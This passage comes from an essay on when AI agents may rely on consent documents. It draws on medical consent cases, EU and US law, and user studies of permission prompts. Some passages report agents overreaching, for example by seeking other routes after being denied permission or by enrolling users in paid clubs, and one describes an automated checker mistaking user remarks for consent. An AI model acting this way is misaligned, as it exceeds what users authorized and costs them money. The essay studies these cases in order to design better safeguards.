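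Institutions can easily overlook the first meaning. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of US physicians mentioned a patient's permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to patients. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it thinks publishing its terms is enough to get users' permission.

### How much understanding is enough?

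Even careful consent procedures often leave people confused. In a 2015 paper in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of clinical trial participants. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 67% understood the potential risks and side effects. Only 53% understood the use of a placebo, and 52% understood that chance would determine which treatment they received. The figures had not improved in 30 years.

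These participants knew far more than online shoppers, who hardly ever open the terms. About three-quarters of the participants understood what kind of study they were in, while hardly any users know that the booking service has a travel club. This difference weakens the argument a provider could make from the participants' incomplete understanding, that it is unfair to demand understanding from people opening an account on a website.

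Philosophers disagree about whether poor understanding makes consent invalid. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, argues that much depends on who is responsible for the poor understanding. If a physician doesn't mention that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile, and he would have refused had he known, the physician can't rely on the patient's signature. But if the patient receives a clear explanation and chooses to ignore it, his ignorance is his responsibility. Dougherty thinks this also applies to people who tick a box without reading the terms, if the terms are "of reasonable length".

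That condition excludes a lot of boilerplate. A user might fairly take responsibility for ignoring one clear page, but hardly for ignoring documents that would take hundreds of hours a year to read. A short document can also fail the condition if it calls a paid club an "offer".

In Dougherty's other example, Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something as a surprise, and Cameron says yes. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can reasonably complain of not having agreed to that kind of thing. So people can consent to things they can't name in advance, within limits that both sides more or less understand. A user who tells an agent to "book something fun for Saturday" has probably authorized it to book a concert but not a tattoo.

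#### The right not to know

*Online consent* (Chomanski and Lauwaert, 2023) offers what may be the best defence of unread terms. Patients generally have a right to refuse medical information, and their consent can still be valid if they do. The paper's example, borrowed from an older bioethics text, is a Jehovah's Witness who asks his doctors to do everything possible and not to tell him whether that includes blood transfusions. He can't later claim that a transfusion was an assault. On this view, a user who ignores a link to a privacy policy and clicks "I accept" has made a similar choice.

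They also argue that users know more than critics suppose. In one survey they cite, 91% of Americans thought companies tracked at least some of what they did online or on their phones. In another, 81% of respondents knew that Google collects data to target advertisements.

This works fairly well for familiar practices such as targeted advertising, but not for the club. The patient knew that a transfusion was possible and chose not to hear about it. Chomanski and Lauwaert themselves think his consent would be suspect if he had told the doctors about his faith without knowing that surgery might involve a transfusion. A user who skips the booking service's terms is like that uninformed patient, because nothing has suggested to them that a paid club might be involved.

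Their argument is more useful when a user tells the agent directly, "Deal with the small print, I don't want to hear about it." The agent should usually respect that for baggage rules and check-in times, but the user would presumably still want to hear about a new monthly charge.

### Which actions a consent covers

Valid consent to one action isn't consent to every related action. Philosophers call the set of actions that a consent permits its *scope*. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of a woman who lets a friend stay in her summer house. Her consent may or may not cover the friend bringing a partner or a dog.

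One view is that the scope of consent depends on what the owner intended to permit. This gives her the most control, but her friend can't read her mind. Suppose she says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, and the friend's dog is a Labrador. Most people would think the Labrador is welcome, even if she privately wanted to keep Labradors out. Another view adds that she must communicate her intention to the friend, but it still requires the intention, so it would also exclude the Labrador.

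Dougherty's book proposes that an action falls within the scope of someone's consent if there is enough evidence that they meant to include it. The relevant evidence is whatever is available to the other party, plus whatever they would learn from the checks they ought to make. It can include customs, earlier conversations and knowledge of the person. The evidence has to be stronger when a misunderstanding would do more harm.

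On this account, as in agency law, the form is only part of the evidence, so an agent can't defend itself by saying it had nothing else to go on. The other evidence counts strongly against authorization for the travel club. The evidence on the non-refundable fare is inconclusive, but the agent could get better evidence by asking one question.

Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, thinks Dougherty confuses having consent with having checked for it. Suppose you ask to meet some friends in my back yard, and I nod and say yes just as a passing train drowns out my words. Ichikawa thinks I have consented, although you should check before inviting anyone. If you don't check, you have been careless about my rights but haven't violated them. On Dougherty's view, my consent doesn't cover the gathering until you have better evidence. This seems odd, because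 you could bring the gathering within my consent by investigating, without my doing anything more.

An agent should check on both views, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them. The difference matters more when someone reviews the agent's decisions. If a user did mean to allow non-refundable fares, but the agent bought one on a guess, then on Ichikawa's view the agent had permission but was careless, and on Dougherty's it had no permission. Both views find that the agent did something wrong, which a reviewer who looked only for unhappy customers would miss.

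Woodard's main practical complaint is that Dougherty's principle demands too much, because people would have to weigh customs, personal history, stakes and the burden of investigating before they knew what they could do. Software can process more of this than a house guest can, but a user may mind an agent searching their messages much more than they would mind the non-refundable fare it was checking about, so a direct question is often less intrusive.

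### How medicine dealt with blanket forms

In March 1958, Dolly Rogers went into hospital in Shreveport, Louisiana, to have her appendix removed. Her surgeon, Keith Mason, removed it along with her uterus, ovaries and fallopian tubes. She had been seeing him because she wanted a child and couldn't conceive. When she sued, the defence pointed to a form she had signed on admission, which authorized whatever treatment the doctors found necessary "to perform this operation".

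In *Rogers v. Lumbermens Mutual Casualty Company* (1960), the Louisiana Court of Appeal called the form "so ambiguous as to be almost completely worthless". The form didn't name the operation, so it couldn't show that the patient had agreed to it. The judges also considered that Mason knew she had spent years trying to have a child. She would hardly have agreed to an operation that made this impossible unless it was absolutely necessary.

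The court accepted that Mason had acted in good faith and did not criticize his medical judgment. But Mason admitted that there was no emergency, and nobody went to ask Rogers's husband, who was waiting one floor below. The court awarded Rogers $3,500 and her husband $300 for medical expenses.

An agent that finds a good-value travel club halfway through a booking has much less at stake than Mason did, but it could make the same excuses by citing a general consent form, good intentions and a sound opinion about what would benefit the person. Messaging a traveller is also much easier than consulting a patient under anaesthetic.

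#### Examinations under anaesthesia

Hospitals went on using broad forms for other purposes. Teaching hospitals have let medical students practise pelvic examinations on anaesthetized patients. These patients were often there for an unrelated procedure and didn't know about the examination (Healthcare Brew, 2024). A common defence was that they had signed an admission form saying students might take part in their care.

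In 2003, Peter Ubel and colleagues published a survey of medical students in the Philadelphia area. Of those who had finished a rotation in obstetrics and gynaecology, 90% had performed pelvic examinations on anaesthetized patients. Students who had finished the rotation also placed less importance on asking permission than those who hadn't, which suggests that people can get used to relying on a form.

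In a Canadian survey published by Wainberg and colleagues in 2010, 72% of women expected to be asked before a student examined them under anaesthesia. Yet 62% said they would agree, and only 14% would refuse.

The 62% figure doesn't justify designing an agent to go ahead for everyone without asking, because a general form doesn't identify the one woman in seven who would refuse. Many of those who would agree also expected to be asked. Being asked about intimate matters seems important in itself, so an agent that acts without asking could wrong even someone who would have said yes.

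A hospital's own account of its consent practices may not be reliable either. *Informed Consent in Clinical Training*, a Portuguese survey, asked about the milder matter of whether teachers always ask patients before letting students be present. Among the teachers, 81% said they did, but only 28% of students agreed.

New US federal guidance issued on April 1, 2024 requires hospitals to obtain informed consent before students perform breast, pelvic, prostate or rectal examinations for training, particularly on patients under anaesthesia, according to the AAMC's *CMS Clarifies Informed Consent Required for "Sensitive Examinations"*. A government letter quoted in the American Hospital Association's *CMS updates informed consent guidance for hospitals* (2024) adds that patients have a right to refuse examinations done for teaching. Hospitals that ignore the rule can lose Medicare and Medicaid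 payments, according to JD Supra, and a growing number of states had already passed their own laws.

Regulators required hospitals to get consent for the examination itself, rather than describe these examinations more fully in the admission form. The equivalent for a booking service is to ask the user about the club when the agent is about to join it, rather than lengthen the clause about offers.

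### Facebook's experiment on its users

Facebook relied on a privacy document in much the same way in a study of emotions published in 2014. For one week in January 2012, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. For some users, the software left out a share of friends' posts with positive words, and for others it left out posts with negative words. The researchers then measured the words these users wrote themselves.

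The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about 0.1% fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, stated that all users had agreed to Facebook's data use policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". This claim was wrong by almost any medical standard, because nobody had described the study to the users or offered them a way to opt out. The policy in force at the time didn't mention research, as Kashmir Hill reported in *Forbes*. Facebook added the word four months after the experiment.

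In July 2014 the journal published an "expression of concern" but didn't retract the paper. It noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules on human research. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal was still concerned that the methods may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

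The legal scholar Michelle Meyer offered a better defence, arguing that an ethics board could reasonably have approved the study without ordinary consent because the risk was so small. US rules allow this for some low-risk research. Whether or not she was right about this experiment, she didn't have to claim that people had agreed to something they had never heard of. An AI company can similarly argue that its agent may give an airline a user's email address because the act is harmless and the task requires it. If the company can defend an action only by citing the terms, that is a reason to doubt that the action is justified.

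### Consent under data protection law

European data protection law turns several of these ideas into legal requirements. Article 4(11) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Article 7 adds some practical rules:

- The firm must be able to prove that the person consented.
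- If a document also deals with other matters, the request for consent must stand out from them and use plain language.
- People can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.
- In judging whether consent was free, authorities must consider whether the firm made a service conditional on data use that the service didn't need.

The last rule covers consent bundled with terms. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, presumes that consent isn't freely given if it's a non-negotiable part of the terms and conditions. France's regulator fined Google €50 million in 2019 partly for such bundling. People setting up an account had to accept Google's terms and all of its data processing together, so the regulator found that their consent to personalized advertising wasn't specific.

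In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing a company to place cookies and track the visitor's browsing. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent, because a visitor might not have read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't consent to the cookies either. The court did not decide whether a company may require people to accept advertising to enter a lottery.

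In *Orange Romania* (2020), staff at a phone company had customers sign contracts saying they agreed to let the company keep copies of their identity documents. The court held that such a contract couldn't prove consent if the company had ticked the consent box itself before the customer signed. An AI agent that ticks a data-sharing box on its provider's behalf seems to create much the same problem, although the court wasn't considering software.

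The GDPR lets a firm use data without consent when it needs the data to perform a contract with the person, which would normally cover sending an email address to the airline. If the service wanted to sell the user's travel history to a hotel chain, it would probably need consent, and the clause about "partners" wouldn't be specific enough.

Specific consent is harder to obtain when nobody can foresee what a system will do with the data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the example of a voice actor who allows a company to use recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model could also imitate the actor making political endorsements. They also discuss the US retailer Target, which worked out from shopping habits that some customers were pregnant. An agent with calendar access could make similar guesses from a series of clinic appointments, and someone who connected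 the calendar to avoid clashing flights wouldn't have had that in mind.

#### OpenAI's privacy-policy defence

US law gives more weight to a general policy. In July 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss a suit by Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user who alleges that the company wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI argues that she consented to the alleged disclosures by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026).

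Under the GDPR, accepting a general privacy policy would be weak evidence of consent, since the policy covers many uses of data at once. The argument that acceptance amounts to consent is much more plausible in California, but it doesn't succeed automatically. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), Google argued that Chrome users had consented to its data collection by accepting its general privacy policy, although Chrome's own privacy notice seemed to promise narrower collection. The Ninth Circuit held that the test is whether a reasonable user reading the disclosures would think they were consenting to the particular practice.

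That test is about an imaginary person who reads the disclosures. It protects users from misleading policies, but a clear policy could still pass even if no user opened it. OpenAI may therefore have a good legal defence without showing that Couture knew where her queries might go or would have agreed to it.

### The US rule on subscriptions

For the travel club, American law is unusually close to the medical standard. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires sellers to disclose the material terms before taking the customer's billing details, obtain the customer's "express informed consent", and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

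Congress passed the law because of schemes very similar to the one in the flight case. A 2009 Senate investigation examined three companies that sold membership clubs to people who had just bought something else online, such as flowers or plane tickets. The original retailer passed the customer's card details to the club seller, so people could join without entering a card number. Many learned they had joined only when they noticed the monthly charge. Investigators estimated that the three companies and their retail partners had made more than $1.4 billion this way.

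The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, advised sellers in 2021 to get consent to the renewing charge separately from the rest of the transaction. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime.

Agents could bring the old problem back, because an agent that already holds a user's card can join a club without the user entering a card number or seeing a button. The provider might argue that the agent's click was the user's express consent. That click might be enough to form a contract under the laws on electronic agents, but it is hard to see how the consent could be informed if the price was shown only to the software.

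### Are medical standards too heavy for everyday transactions?

A consent process like the one for surgery would be excessive for buying a plane ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in most sales, the law doesn't require sellers to disclose everything relevant or check that the buyer has understood it. Medicine also involves people's bodies, and a patient can withdraw consent at almost any point, whereas someone who has sold a car can't take it back just because they changed their mind.

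Too many requests also lead people to approve carelessly, as *Automated Informed Consent* (Andreotta and Lundgren, 2024) observes of cookie pop-ups. If an agent asked permission at every step of a booking, the user would probably approve the travel club along with everything else.

The usual reply is that the standard for consent should rise with the stakes, as it roughly does in medicine. Surgery involves a long conversation and a signed form, while a patient having a routine blood test just holds out an arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a nurse with a queue of patients needn't explain the remote risks of a clean needle, even to someone who knows nothing about them.

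This seems right for the email address, which needs no permission beyond the request for a flight. It also makes sense for the fare, where the user could lose $500. But the club costs only $15 a month. If stakes meant only the amount of money, the agent would need clearer permission for the fare than for the club, which seems wrong, at least for a user whose travel dates are nearly certain.

According to the encyclopedia's account of medical consent, consent also needs to be more robust when a decision is private or depends heavily on personal values, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. The service that runs the agent may well earn money from the club, and nobody supervises the agent when it signs the user up. The charge also continues until the user notices it. Since most people would refuse the club, an agent that guesses they want it will usually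 be wrong.

Judging the stakes is difficult. A $15 charge looks trivial to a provider with a million customers, but it could trigger an overdraft fee for a user whose bank account is almost empty. Small permissions also add up. A user might not mind one company knowing their arrival time but object to 20 companies knowing it. One approach from public health is to rank broad types of intervention in advance by how intrusive they are and set the consent needed for each. A provider could do this for an agent's actions, though it would have an incentive to rank its own products among the least intrusive.

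Some requirements shouldn't vary with the stakes. A blood test is routine, but a nurse still can't hold down a patient who refuses one, or exploit a patient's ignorance to get a sample. Similarly, if a user has said "no extras", an agent shouldn't add a $2 seat upgrade, even if the terms allow it.

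## Choosing to act, ask or decline

A user who says "no extras" has told the agent to decline the seat upgrade. Most users say less than that, and the agent still has to decide whether to accept, ask or decline when the airline's page offers a cheaper fare with no refunds. Contract law, agency law, surveys and medical ethics are all relevant to that decision, but the agent has to apply them together to a single action, usually within seconds.

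### A procedure for one action

A workable order is:

1. Find what the user asked for, including anything the task needs and anything they ruled out. As with actual authority, the test is what the agent can reasonably believe the user wants.
2. Read the document as evidence of what a customer of this service would expect. A clause counts for little if hardly anyone knows about it, and for nothing if a court would probably refuse to enforce it.
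3. Estimate the chance that the user would refuse the action if the agent described it plainly, starting from the user's own words and past choices.
4. Consider how much the user would lose if the estimate is wrong, whether they would notice, and whether anyone could undo it.
5. Act, ask or decline, and tell the user which.

The agent considers the request before the consent terms because, if it started with the terms, it would find permission for almost anything and then have to look for reasons not to use it.

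An agent can decline an extra and still complete the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should hold back, gives credit to an agent that completes the safe parts of a job, leaves the risky part undone and says so, but not to one that silently picks one reading of an unclear request. In the flight case, the agent would book the flight and add a line such as "I didn't join the travel club, which costs $15 a month."

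An agent that declines an action must also decline close substitutes for it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. Looking for another route is helpful if a website is down, but an agent that isn't allowed to join a club shouldn't start a free trial that turns into a membership.

### Why limits deserve more deference than grants

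Suppose the booking service's terms let it share data with partners but promise never to give them a user's travel history. The agent should give the promise much more weight than the permission.

The provider wrote both sentences. A permission it wrote for itself mainly shows what the provider wanted, whereas a promise restricts the provider, and a careful user may have chosen the service because of it. Using a permission that the user would have refused is also a worse mistake than respecting a limit that the user would have waived, because the hotel chain already has the data, while an unnecessary question takes the user only a few seconds to answer.

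Some designers give limits the same priority when users write the rules themselves. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each action. If the user has said "never send files outside this folder to other people", ConLeash blocks any action it detects as breaking that rule, even if the user has also given broad permission to send email.

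An agent should not treat every restriction in a consent document the same way. A disclaimer of liability protects the provider and gives the agent no guidance on how to act. Other restrictions protect third parties. A user can waive a promise about their own travel history but not one about a fellow passenger's, because that promise protects the passenger. If a user clearly asks for something ruled out by a limit meant to protect them, the agent should mention the limit and ask whether to proceed, since the user may have changed their mind.

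### The flight case in numbers

A rough calculation shows how the chance of rejection and the size of the loss work together. It needs five quantities, with the amounts in dollars:

- *p* is the chance that the user would reject the action.
- *L* is what the user loses if the agent takes an action they would have rejected.
- *B* is what the user gains if the action is welcome.
- *c* is the cost of asking, here $0.25 for a moment's interruption.
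- *r* is the share of requests that the user approves without considering them (rubber-stamping), here 0.5.

The three choices then have these expected values:

- acting: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
- asking: (1 − *p*)*B* − *c* − *rpL*
- declining: 0

Asking keeps the whole benefit of the action, because a user who wants it will say yes. It prevents only part of the loss, because some users approve without looking at actions they would have refused if they had looked. If the agent declines, the booking goes ahead without the action, so declining the non-refundable fare means buying the refundable one.

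The inputs below are illustrative. The $40 gain on the fare is the saving from buying a $500 non-refundable ticket instead of a $540 refundable one. The $100 is roughly what a traveller with a 26% chance of cancelling should expect to lose by making that choice. The $60 loss on the club is four months of charges before the user notices.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *B* | Act | Ask | Decline | Best choice |
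|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Give the airline an email address | 0.02 | 5 | 20 | 19.50 | 19.30 | 0 | Act |
| Buy the non-refundable fare | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | −16.00 | 3.75 | 0 | Ask |
| Join the travel club | 0.9 | 60 | 2 | −53.80 | −27.05 | 0 | Decline |

The results for the email address and the club don't depend on how attentive the user is. Even if the user considered every request carefully, asking would cost 25 cents in each case, to avoid an expected loss of 10 cents for the email address and for an expected benefit of 20 cents for the club.

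The fare decision is much more sensitive to these probabilities. If the chance of rejection were 0.5 instead of 0.4, asking would be worth −$5.25, and the agent should buy the refundable ticket. At 0.4, asking is better than declining only if the user rubber-stamps fewer than about 59% of requests.

Reversibility reduces *L*. Many airlines refund a booking if the customer cancels within 24 hours. If the user will see the agent's message in time to cancel, a wrong guess might cause only $5 worth of inconvenience. Acting is then worth $22.00 and asking $22.75. The difference is small enough that the agent could reasonably buy the ticket and report it if the user is asleep and the price is about to rise.

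Few studies have measured *p*, the chance that the user would reject a charge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. In the group that had to approve every action, 35% accepted $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 32% accepted a $25 lounge pass. The chance of rejection was therefore roughly two in three for a one-off extra. This suggests that 0.9 may be a little high for a monthly charge, though no real money was involved and some people may have approved the extras without thinking. Even at 0.65, declining the club is still clearly the best choice.

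#### Benefit can't replace permission

The formula has a serious flaw if an agent uses it alone. Suppose the agent could add a 40-cent charity donation to the fare. Nine users in ten would refuse, but the tenth would value it at $5. Under the formula, acting is worth 14 cents, asking 7 cents and declining nothing, so the agent would add the donation even though most users would not want it.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this result in a more elaborate calculation that also includes the value of waiting to learn more. It treats authorization as a condition that an action must meet before the agent weighs its benefits and drawbacks. An agent that doesn't know whether it is authorized can ask, but it can't act, however large the expected benefit.

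They also keep a record of permissions separate from the agent's guesses about the user. The record changes only when the user gives, alters or withdraws permission in a way the system can verify. Even if the agent is 95% sure the user would agree to something, the record stays the same.

Applying this too strictly would make the agent ask about the email address. A designer can avoid that by treating a request as permission for whatever the task needs, as agency law does. The agent then needs the calculation only to choose among actions that the request could reasonably include, and to decide whether anything else is worth asking about. The calculation should count only the user's benefit and exclude any commission.

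### How asking becomes boilerplate

Asking the user for permission helps only if the user thinks about the answer. Before their experiment, Li and colleagues asked their 16 participants how they dealt with permission prompts from agents. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

The participants then completed nine tasks involving files, commands and messages. Six of the tasks compared ConLeash with an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Each participant did three of these with ConLeash and three with the ordinary prompt. The ordinary "Always Allow" covers every later use of a tool, so permission to email a brochure to a customer also covers emailing a tax return to a stranger. ConLeash offered lasting permissions with narrower limits, such as certain files and recipients.

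Participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. These permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's later tool use, which spared participants many prompts. In the remaining three tasks, participants wrote their own limits. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 limits and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

People seem more willing to make a permanent decision about a permission when it is narrow. But the study had only 16 participants, and the researchers were testing their own tool. The study also doesn't establish that people read ConLeash's prompts more carefully than ordinary ones.

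Anthropic has published much larger figures for Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. So the company also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

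The testers had none of their own files at risk, so people guarding their own work might do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also used the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. These caveats don't explain the fall over the course of a session as easily.

If everyone who approved the dangerous command did so without thinking, *r* is about 0.86. Asking about the fare is then worth −$10.65, so the agent should buy the refundable ticket without asking. Trivial questions, such as one about the email address, make the user less likely to think about the fare, even if asking them seems considerate. If a run of them raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.86, the fare question would be worth about $14 less, far more than the 25 cents counted as the cost of each interruption.

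Prompts also fail when people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect, which is like asking a traveller to approve "fare class Q" without explaining what it means.

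A log of 50 such approvals is hardly better evidence of what the user wanted than one click on the terms of service. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, argue that a person "in the loop" can provide oversight only if they understand the situation and have the authority and means to intervene.

#### Better questions

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, but people also seem to engage more with a question about the whole job than with an interruption in the middle of it. A booking agent could therefore show one summary before it pays, listing the flight, the price and any choices still open.

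The wording can also change the effect of a careless answer. If the agent asks "Approve this fare?", an inattentive user can end up with a non-refundable ticket by clicking yes. If it asks "Refundable for $540, or non-refundable for $500?", the user has to choose between them. If the user doesn't reply before the price changes, the agent can buy the refundable ticket. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which for a fare means whether it is refundable.

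### Settling permission in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to have users set rules before the agent starts. Yan compared this with two alternatives. One group of participants set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. A second group approved or denied each of the agent's 18 actions. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the participants.

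The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the third group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything case by case. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action that went beyond the assigned tasks, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

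Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a person can want a lounge pass they didn't ask for. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random. Still, only 16 of the 140 rules were "never" rules, so a provider shouldn't assume that a settings page will capture everything its users would refuse.

#### Narrower grants

When Claude Code runs in auto mode, it keeps narrow permissions that the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. It ignores very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let dangerous commands bypass the automated check.

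That check makes a mistake much like relying on terms of service. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence", a term that also fits the clause about offers.

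Narrow permissions should also expire. Someone who lets an agent use their card for a trip in June hasn't agreed to let it use the card in December. ConLeash can't yet handle a permission such as "allow for today", but time limits are a standard part of some new payment systems.

#### Signed payment mandates

A *payment mandate* is a signed digital record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy and how it may pay. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has contributed to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online authentication, is one system for creating these mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the finished basket and signs for it. If the user won't be present, they sign constraints beforehand, and the agent later fills the basket and signs it with its own key. The seller must then check the basket against the constraints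 before completing the sale. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.

In the flight case, the user could sign an authorization, valid until midnight, for one refundable flight costing at most $600. A seller following the protocol would have to reject an order for a $650 ticket or a club membership. This improves on the usual situation, in which the airline cannot know about the $600 limit.

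The weak point is that the agent drafts the mandate. AP2 requires the signing screen to run on ordinary, predictable code that a language model doesn't control, but no protocol can make people read the screen. If the booking service's agent writes "travel purchases up to $600" and the user signs without looking, the club is allowed again, and the provider now has a cryptographic signature as evidence. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes these records as evidence of what a user actually approved. They are good evidence of what the user signed but don't show as reliably that the user understood it. Payment mandates also don't cover data sharing that involves no purchase.

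#### Showing terms before acceptance

When an agent reaches a third party's terms, it could stop and show them to the user. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, recommends that developers have agents do this, or at least keep a log of accepted terms and present it afterwards. Their reasoning is partly commercial, since websites want their human users to be bound by their terms and may block agents that can't show valid acceptance.

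Asking the user to accept an airline's terms before the agent books would help the website prove that it had a contract. It would do little for users if the agent showed them the full conditions, since they would skip them as they do now. A short notice of the refund rules and change fees would be more useful. Reporting afterwards is fine for terms the user can still get out of, but too late for a fare that is already final.

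#### Agents that read terms for consumers

An agent could also compare a document with its user's preferences and refuse on their behalf. In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Frank Pasquale and Vanna Carter imagine a short interview about privacy, similar to the "Five Wishes" form for planning end-of-life care. The agent would use the answers to flag unwanted clauses and reject them. The technology is plausible, since an earlier project, CLAUDETTE, detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses after training on only 50 consumer contracts.

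A refusal is less useful if the company responds by withdrawing its service. Pasquale and Carter therefore suggest a law that would stop firms from cutting off existing customers for rejecting new terms. They also hope that trusted organizations such as Consumer Reports will provide the agents.

Their main worry is that the companies that want the data will provide the privacy agents themselves. Search engines once clearly separated advertisements from other results, then gradually blurred the difference. An industry-built privacy agent could similarly play down bad terms, or collect data itself while claiming to explain them. App stores could also rank it above stricter rivals. The possible remedies they discuss include licensing, a legal duty of loyalty to the user, and agents that the government builds or subsidizes.

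Even a loyal agent might accept deals that are harmful in aggregate. A bank could offer each customer a small discount for permission to track their activity in other apps. Each customer might reasonably accept, and the bank would end up with a very valuable view of all their lives. An agent that only checks whether its user would reject the deal can't solve this problem, because the user would accept it. Pasquale and Carter propose, as a starting point, that customers receive 66% of the value of their data.

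The conflict of interest is more immediate in the travel club case, because the booking service wrote the clause and runs the agent that interprets it. An independent agent would have less reason to read "offers" broadly.

### Is this paternalistic?

When deciding whether to use a permission in a document the user accepted, an agent following the procedure considers only what the user would reject. It could fairly be accused of treating adults like children if it instead refused whatever it considered unwise. Asking about a fare also leaves the decision with the user, which enrolling them in a club does not.

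The complaint has more force when an agent declines without asking. On the numbers above, one user in ten would like the travel club, and an agent that never mentions it has hidden an option from that user. Christoph Busch, whom Pasquale and Carter quote, warns that agents could become "a highly paternalistic instrument" for restricting choice. Mentioning the club in the booking confirmation mostly solves this, because the user doesn't have to respond. The agent should also allow for changes in preference, since someone who refused every subscription last year may want one now.

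#### Users who want to delegate everything

Some people don't want an agent to ask them at all. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Greenwood and Stern describe human review as a well-intentioned "speed bump" that removes much of the benefit of having an agent. They would let users set their preferences once. An agent could then, for example, arrange flexible cancellation terms for a trip to Paris to suit the user's tolerance for risk. They still accept human oversight for now, particularly for expensive or complex transactions.

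Users are entitled to delegate choices to an agent. If a user says, "Pick whichever fare you think is best and don't ask me," they are much less likely to reject a reasonable choice, and the agent should just buy a ticket. The instruction must be in the user's own words, as it must when a client doesn't want to hear about a commission.

Broad delegation still needs limits. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes four levels of delegation, from an agent that only prepares a purchase for the user to confirm to one that carries out a whole chain of transactions. The higher levels come with tighter controls, such as budgets, lists of approved services and a way to stop the agent. A user who delegates a $600 booking has probably not authorized a charge that continues after the trip.

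Broad delegation is also a poor default. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many shoppers are wary of letting agents make the final decision. In Yan's experiment, participants chose "allow" for only 10 of 140 rules.

### Predictability and users who disown a choice

The procedure governs what the agent does before a sale and doesn't give the user a new right to cancel afterwards. Under the ordinary rules on apparent authority and attribution, an airline can therefore usually rely on a ticket it has sold staying sold. This addresses an objection businesses might raise, that they can't plan around what each customer would have wanted.

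Sellers could even have more certainty than they do now. EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card-payment specifications, has released a draft framework for agent payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorized. Rida describes a European equivalent, in which a digital identity wallet could carry a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person.

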